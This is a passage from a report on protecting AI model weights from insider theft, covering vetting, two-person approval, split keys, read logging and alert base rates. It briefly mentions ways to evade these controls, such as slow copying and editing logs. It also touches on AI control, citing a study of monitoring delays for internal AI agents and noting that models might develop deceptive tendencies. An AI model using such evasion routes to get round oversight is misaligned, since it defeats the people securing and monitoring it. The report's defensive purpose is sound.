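A lab can restrict access to ideas less strictly than access to files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That combination looks sensible for research copies, because researchers can discuss a checkpoint freely and query it without being able to download it. Strict limits on file access also protect any ideas the weights would reveal.

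AI tools can bypass these divisions. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer a user's question with information from a document that user isn't allowed to open. The assistant should have access only to what its user is allowed to open.

### Vetting the people who get access

However small a group is, the lab has to trust its members. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

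| Sensitivity level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic corporate access | Background disclosure; rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 2 | Background disclosure | As at level 1 | As at level 1 |
| 3 | Background disclosure | More intensive | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
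| 4 | Also verified interviews with the person and their referees | More intensive again | Also notice of travel and acknowledgement of two-person approval |
| 5: custodians of weights | As at level 4; rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems | Also special custodian rules and restrictions after leaving |

The background disclosure is modelled on the SF-86, the form for US security clearance applicants. The lab screens people again when they move to a more sensitive role. If monitoring suggests that someone is a risk, the lab can also rescreen them and suspend their access. Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that frontier AI companies generally, not just those aiming at SL5, have programmes to detect insider threats.

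The draft's rule on hardened rooms could make the highest level, custodian, much larger than its title suggests. Only people at this level, level 5, may enter the rooms unescorted, and every workstation on the sealed research network has to be in one. Taken literally, this means a researcher who never touches a weight file would need either a custodian's clearance or an escort all day. A lab would probably want to create a separate clearance for these workrooms and reserve the custodian level for people who handle weights or their keys.

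Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but they doubt it is enough against the most capable states. A company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

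Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering personnel security, hardware, software and buildings. Government help could bring its own restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights, at the highest level of their scheme, to people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. That could exclude some of the researchers who developed the insights.

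### What separation costs research

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic case for and against strict separation. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, its director, General Leslie Groves, defended his rule that people should know everything their job required and nothing else. He thought this improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept people focused on their own work.

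The physicist Richard Feynman gave a different account in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose. They completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for, they worked nights, invented better methods, and completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. But Feynman had also taken over the group, and it had learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

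His other example concerns safety at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the bombs. Another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, visited and saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution. The army had assumed this was safe because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a lethal chain reaction. Nobody at the plant knew this, because the army had kept the relevant physics from them. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and explained the danger, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

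The Oak Ridge engineers needed only some facts about neutrons, not the design of the bomb, which supports the case for separation. But they couldn't have requested facts they didn't know existed, so somebody with wider knowledge had to see the plant first.

Espionage is the best argument for the strict separation Groves wanted. Los Alamos was more open internally than he liked, with regular meetings where scientists from different divisions discussed their work. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter separation might have reduced what he could pass on, though he worked on the bomb's central problem and needed to know a good deal about it. He had also passed British security checks, so government vetting would not have stopped him either.

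There is much less evidence about the burden these restrictions place on AI labs. The experts in the RAND study disagreed sharply about measures that hurt productivity and collaboration. Most people on both sides accepted that security was necessary and that strict measures were a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it in a particular organisation. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the people who would bear most of the burden had little say in the discussion.

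Duplicated work is probably the easiest drawback of restricting access to reduce. If teams can't see one another's results, one might repeat another's mistake, such as the K2 Team's failed mathematics run. A searchable list of short notes on failures would help, without giving anyone access to the weights. A spy could learn from the list what doesn't work, which is valuable too, but for most experiments the benefit seems worth that risk.

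Making sure that safety staff aren't shut out is harder. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She wasn't describing a security rule, but strict secrecy would make it easier to leave out the people responsible for oversight and harder for them to object, since safety researchers can't ask to test a model they don't know about.

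A lab can give its safety team a list of all models above a certain protection level, with the right to query them by default. It can also protect employees who report concerns, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at insight level 2. At level 5, however, they restrict staff in the most sensitive compartments to a single compartment, which conflicts with safety review across projects. A reviewer who knew every project's secrets would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. But if each compartment had its own reviewer, the reviewers might not notice that two separate models had developed the same tendency to deceive.

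Query access resolves much of this conflict. A reviewer can run the same tests on both models and compare their answers without learning how either team trained its model or being able to copy the weights. If the answers look suspicious, the reviewer can request temporary access to the training records or the model's internals. The team under review should not be able to refuse that request on its own.

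## Requiring two people to approve access

Need-to-know groups reduce the number of people who can read a model's files, but anyone in the group can still steal them alone. Two-person approval is meant to prevent that by requiring a second person for sensitive actions. The US military has long guarded nuclear weapons this way, and its published rules are far more detailed than anything an AI lab has released.

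### The nuclear two-person rule

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. It also limits the number of people to the minimum the work needs. The manual is still current, and the US Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implements it.

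The U.S. Air Force applies the rule in no-lone zones, which its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) defines as places where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. If someone alone in a zone has the opportunity to tamper, that is a violation even if they touch nothing, and staff must report it.

The U.S. Air Force (2020) replaced those rules with a longer instruction that covers who can form a team. Each member must be certified under a personnel reliability programme, assigned to the task and able to detect a wrong act promptly. Members also take a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80%, and repeat the training every 15 months. A member who sees the other do something wrong must step in immediately.

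Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance can't count as the second person for somebody inside. An unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as an escort, because a single escort would effectively be alone with the weapon.

Hardware also enforces the rule. A vault for critical components can have two padlocks, with no one person able to open both, and motion detectors that report to a staffed location elsewhere. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

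The Air Force now has a more modest goal for requiring two people. In 2013, the goal was to make sure that a lone person "cannot perform an incorrect act". The goal in the 2020 instruction is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is more realistic because one person may not watch the other, or the two may collude.

### The civilian version and the labs' rules

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control AC-3(2) calls for "dual authorization", meaning that two authorised people must approve privileged commands or other actions. Each organisation decides which actions to include and should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the control's text in the SL5 draft.

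AC-3(2) doesn't require either person to understand what they are approving. A related control for system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires both people to have the skills to judge whether someone has carried out an approved change correctly. That is much closer to the nuclear rule, and a lab would benefit from applying it to weights.

Few organisations have to adopt AC-3(2). myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists the 370 controls in the catalogue's high baseline, the set for the most sensitive ordinary systems, and AC-3(2) isn't among its access controls. A lab could therefore meet the high baseline while letting one person open its best model alone.

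Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than that baseline. An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic wants to reduce the chance that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights. It says it borrowed the practice from other security-conscious organisations.

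OpenAI's 2024 rule required more than one person to approve access to research storage accounts that contained "sensitive model weights". This is the clearest public statement that a lab's two-person rule covers research storage, but OpenAI didn't define "sensitive". Approval also applied to a whole storage account, so a single approval may have given access to every checkpoint in it.

The SL5 draft would require two people for operations on covered models and on the keys that protect them, though each lab would choose the exact list of operations. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted class of employee. Thiergart and colleagues consider the second person particularly important because private companies can't vet staff well enough to rely on one person. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times in each hardened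 room, making it a no-lone zone.

Neither lab has made public whether its existing rules cover all research copies. Anthropic defines weights as a model's trained numerical parameters, which on a plain reading includes a checkpoint or a fine-tune, but it hasn't made clear whether staff need a second person's approval to open one. The two labs also haven't disclosed who the second person usually is, how often that person refuses, or whether automated jobs need approval.

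### How much a second person helps

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, through bribery, blackmail or a hijacked account, and that these chances are independent. With 200 people, the probabilities are:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

If one person can take the weights alone, a single malicious or compromised insider is enough for a theft. Requiring a second person to approve access means that a theft would take two such insiders.

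| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Requiring a second person's approval cuts the risk about tenfold in the large group and a hundredfold in the small one. Two-person approval therefore works best after the lab has made the group smaller, and the two measures together lower the risk nearly a thousandfold.

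These figures are too optimistic, mainly because the chances aren't independent. An intelligence service that has recruited one researcher knows it needs another, and its recruit can point out which colleagues have debts or grievances. If the service then has a 50% chance of recruiting a second person, the risk for the group of 200 is about 9%, not 1.7%. For the group of 20 it is about 1%, or 50 times the figure in the table.

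Account hijackings are also correlated, since a malicious update could reach every laptop in the company on the same day. Physical security keys stop a thief who has only stolen passwords, but malware could wait for the owner to tap the key. Assuming that compromises are independent can overstate the risk in one case, because two people compromised by rival attackers are unlikely to cooperate, but this is probably little reassurance.

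Separating requesters from approvers reduces the risk. If 200 people can request access but only ten others can approve it, an attacker needs someone from each group. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 18% × 1%, or about 0.18%, a tenth of the risk when any two of the 200 are enough. The custodian requirement in the SL5 draft works in much the same way. The drawback is that a spy can focus on recruiting one of the ten approvers.

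### An approval workflow or a split key

Thiergart and colleagues accept two ways to enforce two-person approval. In an approval workflow, software holds a request until a second person agrees, then grants access. With a split key, the lab encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people, so no one person has enough of it to decrypt them.

The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and numbers wrap around at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The lab picks a random number, say 5, and gives each of three custodians a share equal to 7 + 5 × the custodian's number:

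- Custodian 1 gets 7 + 5 = 12, which wraps to 1.
- Custodian 2 gets 7 + 10 = 17, which wraps to 6.
- Custodian 3 gets 7 + 15 = 22, which wraps to 0.

The lab then destroys the original key and the random number. Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the key together. Subtracting custodian 1's share from custodian 2's gives the random number, 6 − 1 = 5. Subtracting that from custodian 1's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps to 7, the key. Any other pair can also recover the key, so the lab can still recover it if one share is lost.

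Custodian 1 learns nothing about the key from her share alone. She knows that the key plus the random number comes to 1, but every possible key from 0 to 10 has exactly one random number that fits. A real key works the same way with far larger numbers, and no amount of computing power helps someone who has only one share.

| | Approval workflow | Split key |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces it | Software that controls access | Mathematics, until someone rejoins the key |
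| Who could get round it | An administrator of the software or the storage | Whoever controls the machine that rejoins the key |
| If people are unavailable | The request waits, or goes to someone else | The weights stay locked |
| Ending one person's role | Remove a permission | Issue new shares, and often a new key |
| Record of the reason | Automatic | Needs a separate system |

The main weakness of an approval workflow is its administrator. An engineer who can edit the approval rules or read the storage directly can get the weights without a second person's approval. A split decryption key doesn't depend on that engineer's honesty, but it protects the weights only while they are encrypted. If two custodians rejoin the key on an ordinary computer, an attacker with access to that machine can copy it and later use it without them. The custodians should therefore rejoin the key only inside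 tamper-resistant hardware that won't release it.

An approval workflow is more practical for daily research access than split keys, which would require gathering two custodians each time a job starts. Split keys make more sense for the few master keys that protect all the others, because people rarely need those and the theft of one would be disastrous.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Programs read model weights all day, whereas people seldom handle a nuclear weapon. A thief can also copy weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it would if a weapon were stolen. If two people had to approve every read, they would have to get up several times a night to approve restarts of a training run that crashed as often as Llama 3's.

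A lab's second person also sees much less than one guarding against misuse of a nuclear weapon. An older Department of Energy order on nuclear explosives requires both people to have technical knowledge and to be in a position to detect a wrong act. In the Air Force, the pair must stay together until somebody relieves them or they have secured the weapon. A lab's approver normally reads a form, clicks a button and goes back to other work. The requester may then do something that has little to do with the form. The approver's role is like that of a guard at the entrance, whom the Air Force doesn't count as the second person.

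Labs can fix part of this by having people approve a specific action instead of a period of access. The request would name the exact file, the program that will read it and where the results will go, with a hash for the file and the program. After approval, the system runs the program without giving anyone a command line, so the approver can see what they are approving. If the job crashes, it can restart under the same approval because nothing in it has changed.

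Some work, such as repairing a damaged checkpoint, can't be specified in advance. Two engineers could do it together in a shared session, with the second able to cut the connection. This takes up a second engineer's time, but it should be rare. For all other work, the lab also has to review afterwards what people did with their approvals.

The comparison with weapons fits cryptographic keys best. Both are few in number, people rarely handle them, and a ceremony with two qualified people is a small burden compared with the damage from losing a key or a weapon.

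### Approval by habit

Nearly every request is legitimate, so after a few hundred of them approvers stop reading them. If the 200 researchers each make one request per working day and a proper check takes five minutes, each of ten approvers would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on checks, which they won't keep up for long. If the lab requires approval only for direct access to files, and that produces ten requests a day, each approver would spend five minutes a day.

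A lab can measure how often approvers let bad requests through by planting requests that a careful person would refuse. If approvers let through 6 of 20, a bad request has about a 30% chance with any one of them. A thief who can ask five approvers in turn has an 83% chance that at least one says yes. So the system should choose the approver, and a refusal should stop the request from going to any other approver and alert the security team.

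Software can help reviewers by flagging anything unusual in a request, such as a file the project has never used. Anthropic already uses Claude to help people review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. But a model shouldn't count as the second person approving access to weights, because someone who finds a way to fool it can use the same trick every time.

Deliberate collusion is harder to prevent. NIST suggests rotating approvers, which stops two people from forming a private arrangement. But rotating among many people also gives an attacker more people to recruit, so rotation works best within a small group. The Air Force bans pairing two interim-certified people, and labs should similarly prevent two new employees from approving each other's requests. Employees also shouldn't approve requests from their own manager, who can make refusal unpleasant.

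An approver from another team is less likely to collude but may not understand the work. Approval from a security officer adds little protection if the officer can't tell an ordinary evaluation from a program that hides weights in its results. The best choice is often a researcher with similar skills from an unrelated project. For the few most dangerous actions, a lab could require a security officer as well.

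### Emergency access

Strict access rules need an exception for emergencies. NIST describes an "audited override" that lets people in specified roles bypass access controls under conditions the organisation has defined in advance, such as a threat to human life or to the organisation's critical work. The system records each use.

The nuclear rules also allow exceptions in emergencies, but only narrow ones. The U.S. Air Force lets people deviate from the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to their safety or to a weapon's security, and they must report the deviation afterwards. War exercises don't qualify. Some Department of Defense rules apply even in an emergency, including the rule that nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

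Most emergencies at a lab require restricting access rather than granting it. One person should be able to stop a job, disconnect a cluster or suspend an account immediately, because colleagues can reverse these actions later. Waiting for a second person's approval could allow a theft of model weights to continue.

Few emergencies seem to require one person to read or copy weights alone. A failing storage system might be one, if engineers have to move checkpoints before they lose them, but a launch deadline is not. An override for a storage failure could alert the security team immediately, expire within an hour or so and allow copying only to other protected storage. It should never permit a transfer outside the lab, just as an emergency doesn't authorise anyone to fire a missile.

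An attacker who knows that a crashed training run unlocks the emergency override may crash one deliberately, so the lab should investigate any unexplained failure that occurs just before the override is used. If the key is split, the lab should give shares to people in different time zones so that enough of them are available at any hour. Otherwise, someone will soon keep a complete copy of the key for convenience.

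### Which actions deserve a second person

A second person is most useful when the lab can't undo the action, when it happens rarely enough for a proper check and when a competent colleague could recognise that something is wrong. For a research copy at SL3 or above, that suggests roughly the following:

| Action | Second person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | No | The lab can limit queries and cut them off |
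| Running a program on the weights | For the program, not for each run | Jobs restart too often |
| Opening weight files in any other way | Yes | The person could copy the whole model |
| Moving weights out of protected storage | Yes, for each transfer | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Editing weights, or using master or signing keys | Yes | Damage can spread to later models |
| Changing access lists, network rules or the approval system | Yes | One edit could disable the other controls |
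| Stopping a job or removing access | No | Speed matters, and mistakes are easy to reverse |

Adapters need two-person approval as much as full models do, because their files are so small that limits on outgoing data barely slow anyone copying them out. Copies at SL1 or SL2 mostly don't need it, and requiring it for them would only make approvers more used to approving requests without reading them.

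## Logging and reviewing every read of model weights

A second person can approve a request to open weights, but someone also has to check what the requester did next. This requires a read log that records which person or program read a weight file, when, from where and how much of it. The log gives the security team a chance to notice a theft in progress, though it can't stop one on its own. If a copy later turns up outside the lab, investigators can look up everyone who had read that model.

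### What a log entry needs

Suppose a researcher signs in as usual, opens a half-terabyte compressed model that her project is allowed to use, and copies it to an unauthorized machine. The login log shows an ordinary login, and the log of permission changes is empty because she already had permission. The security team can find the theft only if the lab recorded the read itself.

cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail*, a post on a blog about Amazon's cloud, describes this gap after a leak of credentials. From the default logs, the author could establish that nobody had used the credentials to change the infrastructure. He could not establish whether anyone had used them to download sensitive data.

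A useful entry has at least the five fields below, as well as the time. Standard cloud logs supply only some of them.

| Field | Example | In a standard cloud storage log? |
|---|---|---|
| Person and job | A named researcher; job 4471 | The account, usually; the job, only if the lab adds it |
| File hash | 9f3c41… | No, only the file's name and location |
| Bytes read | 500 GB | Sometimes |
| Destination | Node 212, research cluster A | The requester's network address |
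| Approval reference | Request 1093 | Only if the lab adds it |

AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* describes the log offered for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. The entry for each read records the account and its role, whether the person signed in with a second factor, the source address and the file's name. It may also include the number of bytes, but only for some operations.

At each read, the lab should look up the checkpoint's hash in the registry and add it to the log entry, because anyone can rename or move the file.

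Job numbers and approval references take more work to log. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a program can attach up to four notes to a request, such as a job name, a ticket number or a justification, and Google stores them in the log. But the requester writes these notes, so a ticket number isn't evidence of approval until the lab checks it against the approval system.

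The log should include failed attempts too. If someone using a stolen account tries to open 30 checkpoints and succeeds with only one, the 29 failures are much easier to notice than the successful read.

### Cloud providers leave read logging off

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure don't log file reads unless the customer turns that logging on. AWS classes reads as "data events", which its logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record by default, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. CloudTrail does record management events, such as creating a storage area or changing its settings. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends logging data events for any storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

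Google always records administrative changes, but customers have to enable the log of file reads. Azure doesn't collect a resource's detailed logs until someone creates a "diagnostic setting" for it, as Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* explains. Reads from a research team's new storage account will therefore go unrecorded until someone adds the setting.

Price is a weak reason to leave the logs off. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. Google Cloud charges $0.50 per GiB after each project's first 50 GiB of log data each month. For Azure, Pump's *Azure Monitor Pricing*, a vendor's guide, lists $2.30 per GB on the standard plan after the first 5 GB, and $0.50 and $0.05 per GB on more limited plans. The table applies these prices to one million reads a day, or 30 million a month, assuming two kilobytes per log entry.

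| Provider | Basis of the charge | Approximate monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30 million events | $30, plus storage |
| Google Cloud | 60 GB of entries, mostly within the free allowance | $3 |
| Azure, standard plan | 60 GB of entries, 5 GB free | $127 |

A lab could produce far more log entries than this, because software fetches a large file in pieces. At 8 MB a piece, loading a 14 TB training checkpoint once takes 1.75 million requests, which would cost $1.75 to log on AWS. Even a hundred such loads a day would cost about $5,000 a month to log, which is little for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

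Even with logging turned on, Google Cloud doesn't record access to files that anyone may read, so a checkpoint exposed by mistake can leak without a log entry. When a signed-in user downloads a file in a browser from outside Google's management console, Google Cloud removes the user's email and network address from the entry. A lab can avoid both problems by blocking public access to weights and browser downloads of them.

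Administrators can also exempt named accounts from Google's read log. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* suggests this for internal testing accounts, which are the kind a thief would like to take over. If the lab enables the log for its whole organisation, a single project can't turn it off but can still exempt more accounts. Any change to the list of exempt accounts should therefore raise an alert and need a second person's approval.

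AWS has an older alternative called server access logs, which give more detail about each request. AWS delivers them on a "best-effort basis", usually within a few hours, and doesn't guarantee that every request will appear. They are fine for studying traffic, but a lab that needs to prove who read a checkpoint should use data events.

### Reads that never reach the storage service

Cloud logs cover requests to the cloud's storage service. They miss much of the reading on a research cluster, because jobs often read copies they have already fetched.

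**Shared file systems** are the usual way to give thousands of machines the same fast storage, and programs open files on them as if the files were on a local disk. The operating system can log each time a program opens a file, but logging every read would slow the machine down. Programs also often map a weight file into memory and then use it without making requests that a log could capture. Some network file systems identify a user by a number that the user's own machine supplies, so someone with full control of one machine can read files under a colleague's number. A lab using such a system needs stronger authentication before it can trust the names in its log.

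**Mounted volumes** are virtual disks attached to a machine. The cloud provider can record the attachment but not which files the machine then reads, so a lab can treat every attachment as a read of the whole disk. Snapshots, or saved copies of these disks, need the same care. AWS can log direct reads of a snapshot's contents, but only as data events, which are off by default.

**Cached copies** build up because downloading terabytes for every job wastes time. The first job leaves the checkpoint on the machine's own disk. If the next nine jobs read it from there, the storage log has one entry for ten uses. Wiping the cache after each job fixes this but loses most of the time saved.

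Shared accounts make even a complete log nearly useless. If all 200 researchers run their jobs under one account called "training", every entry names that account instead of a person. The AI Office's Code lists restrictions on account sharing among its general security measures. It is better to give each job a temporary identity that names the person who submitted it and expires when the job ends.

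Encryption can cover the first three gaps together. If the lab encrypts every copy of the weights, each job has to request a key before it can use them, and the key service can log the request no matter where the copy is stored. A key log doesn't show how many bytes the job read, and it misses later reads if jobs can save the key or leave decrypted copies behind. Still, this is probably the best choice for a lab that can build only one log properly.

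### Protecting the log from the people it covers

Anyone who steals weights has a reason to edit the log afterwards. The simplest defence is for the storage system to send its log entries to an account run by security staff, where researchers and storage administrators have no permissions. AWS's guide describes a central store of this kind for a whole organisation's logs.

The central store should also be write-once, so nobody can change or delete an entry before a set date. Microsoft recommends immutable storage for this purpose. The need for write-once storage is another reason not to rely on AWS's server access logs. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, the storage that receives those logs can't have the write-once feature turned on.

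Write-once storage still requires trusting whoever runs it. A hash chain lets other people check the log themselves, because each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. A toy version starts with a hash of zero and, for each entry, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of gigabytes read, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Gigabytes read | Chain value | Gigabytes after Ben's edit | Recalculated value |
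|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Ben | 500 | 7 × 12 + 500 = 584, so 84 | 5 | 7 × 12 + 5 = 89 |
| 3. Cal | 30 | 7 × 84 + 30 = 618, so 18 | 30 | 7 × 89 + 30 = 653, so 53 |

If Ben changes his 500 to 5 and leaves the chain values alone, his entry no longer matches its chain value of 84. He can hide that by recalculating his own value and Cal's, but the chain then ends in 53. Anyone who noted earlier that it ended in 18 will know somebody changed the log.

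Changing 500 to 600 would go undetected in the toy chain because the last two digits stay the same. A real chain hashes the entire entry with a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. The lab also has to regularly send the latest chain value to someone outside the logging team, such as an auditor. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain undetected.

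To check an old entry in a long chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later value up to the one they hold. A Merkle tree makes this quicker. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, covers every entry. A million entries produce about 20 layers, so an auditor who holds the root can check a single entry using about 20 hashes. This also helps with privacy, because the auditor doesn't need to see what anyone else read.

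AWS supports signatures or hashes for checking CloudTrail logs but not server access logs. These checks can't reveal a read that the system never recorded. To look for such gaps, the security team can read a harmless file from each cluster every day and confirm that the log entry arrives. The lab also has to decide whether storage should allow reads when logging fails. Refusing all reads can halt a training run, but allowing them gives an attacker a reason to disable logging. A reasonable compromise is to let running jobs continue, hold their log entries locally for about an hour, and block new access to sensitive models.

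### Why nearly every alert is false

Nobody can read a million entries a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose the lab has a rule that wrongly flags only 0.01% of legitimate reads, and that catches a theft 90% of the time. If there is one theft a year, the numbers are:

False alerts: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 a day, or 36,500 a year

Real alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year

Chance that an alert is real: 0.9 / 36,500.9 ≈ 1 in 40,000

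Checking the alerts would take nearly 17 hours a day at ten minutes each, which is enough work for three full-time analysts. They would probably go a year between real cases and would soon start closing alerts without reading them, just as approvers start granting requests without reading them.

A more sensitive rule hardly helps, because even if it caught every theft, only one alert in 36,500 would be real. Cutting false alerts tenfold helps much more, making about one alert in 4,000 real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example also had a million records a day but assumed two attacks every day, and a useful system could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. With one theft a year, the rule could wrongly flag only about one read in 400 million if half its alerts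 were to be real.

### Narrowing the search

Judging each read separately causes part of the problem. A **volume threshold** applies instead to the total amount each person reads in a day, so the lab checks 200 totals for the 200 researchers rather than a million separate reads. AWS publishes a sample query that adds up each user's downloads in gigabytes. If the threshold wrongly flags 0.5% of those totals, the lab gets one false alert a day. With the same 90% detection rate, about one alert in 400 is real.

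A thief can stay below a daily threshold by copying slowly. The half-terabyte model takes ten days at 50 GB a day. A Google engineer who took the company's AI trade secrets was even more patient, spreading his uploads over about a year. A second threshold on each person's monthly total would catch the ten-day theft, but a one-gigabyte adapter is too small to exceed either threshold.

**Matching reads to approved jobs** works for files of any size. Software can compare each log entry with the file and program named in the approval. If 99.9% of a million daily reads match an approved job, 1,000 a day remain unmatched. Applying the original rule only to those reads produces 36.5 false alerts a year, and about one alert in 42 is real.

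That figure assumes the thief reads the weights outside any approved job. If half of thieves hide inside one, detection falls to 45% and one alert in 82 is real. Comparing how much data each job reads with how much it needs would catch some of the missed thefts. For example, a job that should load a 2 TB model once but reads 4 TB warrants review, although the most likely reason is a crash and restart.

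**Decoy checkpoints** are fake models that nobody has any reason to open, so the lab should investigate every read of one, even one of only a few bytes. The decoys need realistic names, sizes and formats. They also need registry entries, because a thief with access to the registry could otherwise spot them. The lab should tell only a few security staff which entries are fake. It also has to stop anyone from training on the decoys by mistake, and keep its own backup programs and file scanners from triggering alerts.

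If the lab adds 20 decoys to its 340 real models, an intruder who opens ten at random has a 44% chance of opening at least one. A researcher who already knows which model she wants has almost no chance of opening one. Decoys are therefore much better at catching an intruder exploring the system with a stolen account than at catching an insider on the project.

There is decent evidence that decoys affect skilled attackers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues had more than 130 professional security testers attack a network over two days. They varied whether the network contained decoy systems and whether they told the testers about deception. Decoys combined with a warning affected the testers' behaviour most. A lab could therefore tell staff that it uses decoys without weakening them much, which is also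 fairer to staff. The study is weaker evidence about colleagues opening fake checkpoints, because it used decoy computers and outside attackers.

An alert also has to arrive while the lab can still act on it. CloudTrail typically delivers entries within five minutes. On a fast connection, that is soon enough to interrupt a transfer of the half-terabyte model, but the transfer of an adapter would already be finished. A log that arrives hours later is useful only for investigating what happened.

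Delays may be a wider weakness at AI labs. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical lab's controls over internal AI agents from public documents. They concluded that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise sound controls ineffective, and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast agents act. They also found that routine changes in how people work can gradually leave a safeguard poorly calibrated. This could easily happen to a volume threshold, because someone will raise it each time a bigger model sets off too many alerts, and nobody has much reason to lower it again.

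### How well insider detection works

Published evidence on detecting insiders comes mostly from general office activity, and researchers seldom have real cases of spying to test on. One of the more realistic studies is *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues. The monitoring data covered about 5,500 employees of a large company and roughly 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A separate team inserted invented cases of malicious behaviour into the data, and the researchers tried to find them with a range of anomaly detectors.

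Their best result was an area under the curve of 0.979, which means the detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day of one person's activity as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one 97.9% of the time. Even with a detector this good, a company with 5,500 employees would have an average of about 115 innocent people ranked above the malicious one on any given day.

The researchers also looked at the 50 most suspicious days of individual activity. In the best case, this list contained 65 times as many inserted cases as a random list would. If one such day in 10,000 were malicious and the same advantage held, a list of 50 would contain a real case about a third of the time. The rate would be far lower in a lab with 200 researchers and one theft a year, because 200 people produce about 73,000 such days annually.

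Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues later tested neural networks on a widely used synthetic dataset that imitates a company of 4,000 people, in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017). Their best model placed the malicious activity at the 95.5th percentile of suspicion on average. Analysts could therefore ignore most of the data, but nearly 180 people a day would look at least as suspicious as the insider. The result may be optimistic, because synthetic employees are probably more predictable than real researchers, who often change projects and try odd things.

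None of these studies tested detection on model weights, where a lab has some advantages. Few people can read the files, most reads come from scheduled jobs, and the lab knows in advance what those jobs should do. Simple rules based on approvals will probably do better than a detector that looks for any unusual behaviour. But nobody has published a detection rate for weight theft, so the 90% in the example above is an assumption, and it is optimistic if the insider knows the rules.

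Labs could measure their own detection rate by having trusted staff attempt thefts without warning the analysts. The EU Code includes periodic "personnel integrity testing" to validate protections against insiders. Language models could help with the first review of alerts. If a model dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, the original 100 alerts a day would fall to five, but the chance of catching a theft would fall from 90% to 81%. Carlucci and colleagues assume a similar arrangement for internal AI agents, with automatic filters and human auditors who examine only a minority of cases in depth.

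### Staff privacy and how long to keep the log

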